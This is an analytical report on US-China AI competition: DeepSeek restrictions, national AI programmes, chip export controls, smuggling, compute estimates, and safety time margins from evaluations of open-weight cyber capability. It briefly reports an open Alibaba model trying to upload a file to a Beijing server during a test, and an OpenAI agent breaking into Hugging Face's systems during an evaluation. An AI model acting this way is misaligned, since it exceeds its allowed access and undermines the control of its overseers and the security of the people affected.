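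Privacy measures apply to the general public, and a company can end them by complying. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. New downloads resumed there on 28 April after the company changed its privacy policy.

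In Germany, the commissioner concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data were protected in China to European standards. The commissioner left Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the app, so the measure was not a ban.

The security measures in Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic apply mainly to public bodies. These governments' main concern is that Chinese law can require a company to hand data to the state, which a better privacy policy would not change.

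#### Banning an app and banning weights

A government can enforce a ban on an app through app stores and the settings on official devices. Such a ban does not reach downloaded model weights, and running them sends the developer no data by default. The Czech cyber security agency's warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation ran them locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

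A ban on weights would be harder to enforce, and it would need a different justification, such as hidden flaws or political censorship learned in training.

A model run locally still poses some data risk if it acts as an agent with internet access. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one incident does not show intent. An organisation can reduce the risk by blocking the model's outside connections, which it could not do with an app that needs the developer's servers.

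### Plans for independent AI

DeepSeek's low training cost encouraged countries that had assumed they could not afford a model of their own. On 30 January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build one. He said the government had secured access to 18,693 GPUs, and compared that with the roughly 2,000 DeepSeek had used. He also planned to host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, which would keep Indian users' data in the country.

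In April 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it the use of 4,096 H100 chips. Sarvam could use them to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four weeks, not counting the earlier research.

Europe put more emphasis on scale. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That September, Switzerland's public universities released an open model, Apertus, along with its training data and methods. In January 2026 France's defence ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral on French-controlled infrastructure.

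South Korea's programme shows how using cheap open models can conflict with a government's goal of independence in AI. The government chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated the team from Naver, an internet company, whose model processed images using trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Reusing the weights saved work, but the government wanted a model that Korean developers had trained themselves.

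These programmes all began before the American cut-off of June 2026, which strengthened the case for them. Shivam notes that China's draft controls add similar uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. They could keep using the weights they have already downloaded, but access to later versions could depend on Chinese approval.

A country that builds its own models still depends on foreign chips. Sarvam uses Nvidia H100s, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea's government and companies. Mistral and Sarvam have also joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose members pool research, data and computing power to build open models.

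## Do chip export controls lengthen the American lead?

Export controls have probably lengthened the American lead by a few months. American companies have many times more computing power than Chinese ones, partly because of the controls and partly because they spend far more. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation.

### The case that controls lengthen the lead

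A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements to its methods. Its largest training run must also be smaller. Once it releases a model, it needs chips to answer customers' requests, and it cannot use those chips to train the next model. All of this delays its releases. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* stresses the lost experiments, because much of a model's improvement comes from repeated trials.

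As soon as DeepSeek's R1 appeared, supporters of controls argued that access to chips still mattered. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted that DeepSeek had built a powerful model with fewer chips, but said that any developer would still do better with more, according to Kahn. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was some merit in saying controls had failed to restrain China. But he rejected the claim that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips, because DeepSeek's published figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments. In April 2025 Anthropic told the government that American dominance depended on keeping the advantage in computing power.

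Supporters of export controls held their position after K3. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called for tighter controls on cloud access, smuggling and legal chip sales. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argued in December that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. Anthropic, which competes with those developers, has predicted that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

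Export controls can take years to have an effect, because companies keep using the chips and parts they already have. The October 2022 rules blocked Nvidia's best chips, but Nvidia could sell the H800 in China for another year, and DeepSeek was still training on H800s in late 2024. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million units, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

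### The case that they do not

Critics argue that chip scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in the Financial Times after R1's release that China's gains in efficiency were a direct response to the restrictions. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus made a similar argument. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity also led Chinese developers to share models and build on each other's work, because they could not train everything themselves.

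Another objection is that Chinese companies can get around the controls. If they can smuggle chips in or rent them in Malaysia, the rules mainly raise their costs.

The third argument is that without competition from Nvidia, Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, gains customers whose money and technical feedback help it improve. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from August 2025, made this case after Z.ai released a strong model while under American sanctions. The article also pointed out that the model ran on only eight Nvidia chips, but that is the number needed to run one copy and doesn't show how many Z.ai needed for training. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long wanted to sell to China so that developers there keep building on American technology, according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling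 $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*.

The argument about Huawei is compatible with the case for controls, because the same rule could lengthen the American lead now and shorten it in the 2030s. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make China's industry harder to disrupt later. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also predicts that American computing power will prevail if AI progress speeds up sharply this decade, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if that happened in the 2030s.

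### How much computing power does each country have?

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip that does half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100.

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

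These figures count chips by location rather than by user. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and in April 2026 it put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague got the same total by working backwards from China's use of AI, but the match is weaker support than it seems because the second estimate depends on an assumption. ChinaTalk explains that it starts from a need for about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if the true share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

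The Institute for Progress estimated China's total at 4.6 million chips in October 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. Rented foreign capacity, which is included in both figures, would rise from one million to 2.8 million and supply more than 40% of the expected growth. The November rule on remote access could therefore matter more than its late arrival suggests. Without any rented chips, China's total would still rise from 3.6 million to six million.

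### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch's central estimates show that Huawei is behind Nvidia in both the number of chips and the power of each one.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip in 2026 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

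The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.

Even the 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not said where it came from.

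Epoch forecasts that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly put Huawei's computing output at 2% of Nvidia's, even assuming that Huawei would make four million chips in 2027.

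Counting operations per second understates how useful Huawei's chips are for inference, which often depends more on memory speed. The 950DT has memory about as fast as the H100's, and Epoch estimates that the chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's much newer B300. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

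Training on Huawei's chips has gone less well. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to complete a training run on them, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to training on Nvidia chips.

#### Did the controls build up Huawei?

Critics of the export controls were right that Huawei would take over most of Nvidia's business in China. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and its customers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier.

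American rules are only part of the reason Nvidia has lost sales in China. In August 2025, Chinese officials warned companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 and encouraged them to use domestic chips. The United States began considering H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips there in the first half of the year. Looser American rules might therefore not restore Nvidia's sales.

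Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so a larger market share would not let it produce more chips until its suppliers expand. The extra revenue does help pay for that expansion, and any harm to the United States would come after 2028.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The researchers combined two methods. One adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each.

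The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that gets detected is unknown. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records offer a separate clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

Smuggling has weakened the controls but not made them useless. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a large number for China but only about 3% of the world total. Buyers also pay for the risk, sometimes 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price on the resale market.

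### Renting abroad, and Megaspeed

Chinese developers can rent chips that stay outside China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025).

No one knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies do not publish the figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a likely value.

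The Singapore company Megaspeed may have been involved in both renting out and smuggling chips. It developed data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese clients, including Alibaba, according to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. The research group C4ADS (2026) puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

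Those imports contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwell chips, would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. That makes Megaspeed the second-largest case in Epoch's database, although Epoch allows that none of the chips may have reached China.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report*. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, Tom's Hardware reports in *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce's investigators to pause their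 work, and they have made no progress since, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In November 2026 the two departments confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

Supporters of controls can cite the case as evidence that the government has not seriously tried to enforce its rules. Critics can answer that a policy should be judged by the enforcement it gets, and that Nvidia's sales give the company a lasting reason to resist.

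### What do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI show?

R1 is weak evidence that controls fail, because DeepSeek trained on chips that were legal to buy when it bought them. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia designed the H800s used for V3 to comply with the rules. R1 shows what a skilled team could do under loose controls. If Alexandr Wang was right that DeepSeek also had 50,000 H100s, the controls were poorly enforced.

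The claim that scarcity made Chinese developers efficient is plausible for DeepSeek, whose engineers worked hard to get more from each H800, but it does not follow that scarcity gave them an advantage. In Mertens and colleagues' regression on 809 models, Nvidia and Microsoft, which had plenty of chips, got far more out of their computing power than DeepSeek. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could apply them to larger clusters.

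The shortage is easiest to see after a launch. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained that it was slow, and the company admitted it, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Any company can run short after a surge in demand, but Moonshot had the same trouble again a year after K2, when it had to pause new K3 subscriptions.

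Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls.

### The delays of late 2026

The most direct evidence for the controls comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the two companies.

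Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but was behind schedule. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule on remote access could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the delay before then.

Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent computing power overseas. It has released a major model about every six months. It expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas access, and one source thought Kimi K4 might then not arrive until the middle of 2027. The same source said capacity inside China could not make up for the loss. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

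If each new Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out, and the next one follows six months later, the lag grows from four months to ten and averages seven. If the next one follows 12 months later, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen from 3–6 months to about nine.

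These forecasts assume a complete cut-off, which the rule does not guarantee. People inside a company that is running late may also prefer to blame Washington for the delay. Safeguards against distillation improved at the same time, so a longer delay would not by itself prove that chips were the cause.

### How long would the lag be without controls?

The effect of chip export controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag that would exist if China could buy chips freely. If the lag without controls were two months, an actual lag of six would mean that the controls had tripled it. The lag also depends on many things besides controls, so a short lag doesn't prove that they have failed, although critics often cite it as proof. Nobody can observe what the lag would be without controls, and Epoch's record of the gap between the two countries starts in 2023, after the first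 controls, so it offers no earlier period for comparison.

The catch-up formula gives a rough answer, again assuming that each year methods improve threefold and the follower's computing power grows 4.5-fold. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold. The formula then gives a lead of 13 months, the same as the institute expects without distillation (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The observed lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

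One guess is that, without controls, the American advantage would match the ratio of capital spending. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of $764 billion in capital spending by large American technology companies and $102 billion by Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites an estimate that the advantage would be 21- to 49-fold if no American chips went to China.

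| Situation | American advantage | Lead from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, chips in proportion to spending | 7.5-fold | 9 months |
| Estimate for 2026 | 16-fold | 13 months |
| No American chips exported to China | 21- to 49-fold | 14 to 18 months |

On these assumptions, the controls add three to four months to the American lead, or about two if distillation halves every lead. The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, and the formula assumes that controls don't change how fast their computing power grows. It could also be smaller, because the formula gives a longer lead than analysts observe.

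The same method suggests that stopping chip smuggling would lengthen the American lead by about two months. It would remove a third of China's computing power, making the American advantage in computing power 1.5 times as large. Smuggling therefore matters, but stopping it would not bring the lead to Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months unless the United States also curbed distillation.

### What to watch in 2027

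Some results over the next year would support the view that controls lengthen the lead:

- Moonshot loses its overseas capacity, finds no replacement and releases K4 in mid-2027 or later.
- Moonshot and Alibaba, which depend heavily on overseas data centres, fall behind DeepSeek, which has moved further towards Huawei. Safeguards against distillation affect all three, so they would not easily explain the difference.
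- The Chinese lag on a fixed set of private tests rises above nine months and stays there after the next flagship models.
- Huawei's output stalls once its foreign memory runs out.

Other results would count against it:

- A Chinese developer trains a model close to the frontier entirely on Chinese chips. Chan calls this "the real benchmark", and the consultant Paul Triolo considers 2027 critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.
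- K4 arrives in early 2027, no further behind than K3 was, even though Moonshot has lost its overseas access.
- Chinese factories produce HBM much faster than Epoch expects, and Huawei wins large orders abroad as well as at home.

Data centres need licences by 17 February 2027 to keep serving large Chinese customers. If BIS grants most of them, an unchanged lag would be weak evidence about what stricter controls could do.

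## What does a short lead mean for safety measures?

A short lead leaves only months for safety measures. Defenders can use that time to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that can exploit them. The leader can use it to slow down and make its models safer without losing first place. In computer security, open-weight models were about 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026. Experts disagree about how much of such a lead the United States can reasonably give up for the sake of caution.

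### How long do defenders have?

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in computer security, and so of how long defenders have, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suited people with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest suited experts with at least ten years in the field. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack on its own.

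| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the main simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | at least 7 months |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. That range slightly understates V4 Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in computer security even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

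The trend could also reverse. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in computer security that AISI had seen since 2023. AISI's estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those gains.

By July, Kimi K3 had not matched the most capable American models on tests of cyberattack ability. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

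K3 finished the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Well-defended networks would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders or defensive software and didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. Small organisations without security staff therefore probably have less time to prepare than the average lag suggests.

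For some abilities, the time to prepare safety measures may already have run out. In Moonshot AI's own tests, K3.1 Pro came close to the ExploitBench score that the government testers measured for the leading American models in July. If the two results are comparable, anyone could download a model with about that level of ability from 5 November, three and a half months after the joint assessment.

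### Why an open model weakens a closed model's safeguards

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse because every request passes through servers it controls. It can block dangerous requests, check customers' identities, close accounts, improve a faulty filter or withdraw the model. Clark points out that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of companies have this kind of control.

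Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on private computers, where the developer can't monitor or stop them. Before publishing the weights, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

A closed model's safeguards still restrict access to abilities that no open-weight model has. Once an open-weight model can do a task that the closed model's developer blocks, people can use the open-weight model instead. The safeguards then prevent little harm from that task, although they may still block legitimate security work.

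The open-weight model K3 could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than a stronger model that refuses to help, even before it fully catches up. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack tasks.

Low prices also make repeated attempts easier. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could run V4 Pro about 70 times, though it gets less far in each run.

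Defenders can also use open-weight models, and can run them without sending sensitive data to a supplier. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as part of its response. It also argues that an American ban on Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage without removing the threat, because everyone else could still download the models.

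### Can the leader afford to slow down?

In February 2025 Dario Amodei wanted export controls to give the United States a two-year lead over China, so it could use part of that time to work on safeguards. He argued that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pressing ahead (Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*).

David Sacks argues that because the lead is short, the United States should not slow down at all. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in June 2026 he put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the day after K3's launch, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with policies such as bans on new data centres. His argument assumes that such policies slow American developers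 while Chinese developers continue at the same speed.

Competition between American companies also makes caution harder. If one company pauses, another can overtake it within months, even if America's lead over China does not change. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said in an open letter that competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

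#### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

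Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

If every American developer lost six weeks of progress and Chinese developers lost none, a seven-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months. Anthropic's delay sets it back by far less than six weeks, because its other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) considers this a slight underestimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

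The delay therefore uses up little of the lead and only slightly postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic can still do useful work in those six weeks. A thief who copied its model weights could erase its lead at once, so better security may protect more of the lead than the delay uses up.

Outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they never saw Anthropic's original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection but accepts that something in the schedule probably moved. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

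#### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table shows how long such rules might postpone three milestones. The first two estimates are from Lifland, and the third, for superintelligence, is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

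| Waiting period | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days (60 for superintelligence) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The later milestones are delayed by more than the waiting period because the rule applies to each new model. The effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent evidence.

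#### How much of the lead would a slowdown cost?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China would continue at the same speed. Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and can buy training data and practice tasks after prices fall. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

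Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by following the leader. If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the countries' best models might hardly change. A later release gives testers more time but doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Limiting American computing power would slow that growth but also shorten the lead. The lead would shrink by a smaller proportion than the computing advantage, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If methods improve threefold and computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, the catch-up formula implies that halving a 16-fold American advantage would shorten the lead from about 13 months to just under ten. This rough estimate excludes what Chinese developers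 gain from distillation.

ChinaTalk's argument is good evidence against the claim that each month of caution shortens the lead by a month. It is less useful for judging a long slowdown, because nobody has measured how fast Chinese developers would improve without new American models to follow. Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but using up an entire lead of six to 12 months would provide a year at most.

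Opinions on whether a short lead leaves enough time for safety work depend on how hard people think the safety problems are. A few months may be enough to secure a company's weights or finish testing a model. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, but considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate.

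### Proposed responses

Giving defenders early access to a closed model gives them more time to prepare. For example, if an open-weight model matches a closed model five months after the closed model's release, an organisation that received the closed model two months before release has seven months to prepare. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview first to selected organisations. Everyone else still has to rely on software suppliers' fixes and on basic protection, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in.

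According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June.

Testing before release could warn defenders about open-weight models. Clark reports that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an American standards body to which leading developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Government testers did something similar with K3, publishing their assessment on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights.

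But the testers ran only a few tests on K3, and neither government had authority over the Chinese company's decision to publish it. China itself could require safety tests, although its draft export controls would automatically license developers to publish new weights. AISI says no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, and suggests combining measures during training with safeguards, audits and limits on access.

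An agreement between states would let both sides slow down without either giving up its position. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked the American government to support international work on the technical and governance tools such an agreement would need. The AI Futures Project goes further in its "Plan A", in which the United States and China pause frontier development for a couple of years and check that nobody cheats. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the political cooperation the plan requires to a fairy tale.

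The US and Chinese governments have so far been unreceptive to a slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, and China's state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have taken the smaller step of agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.
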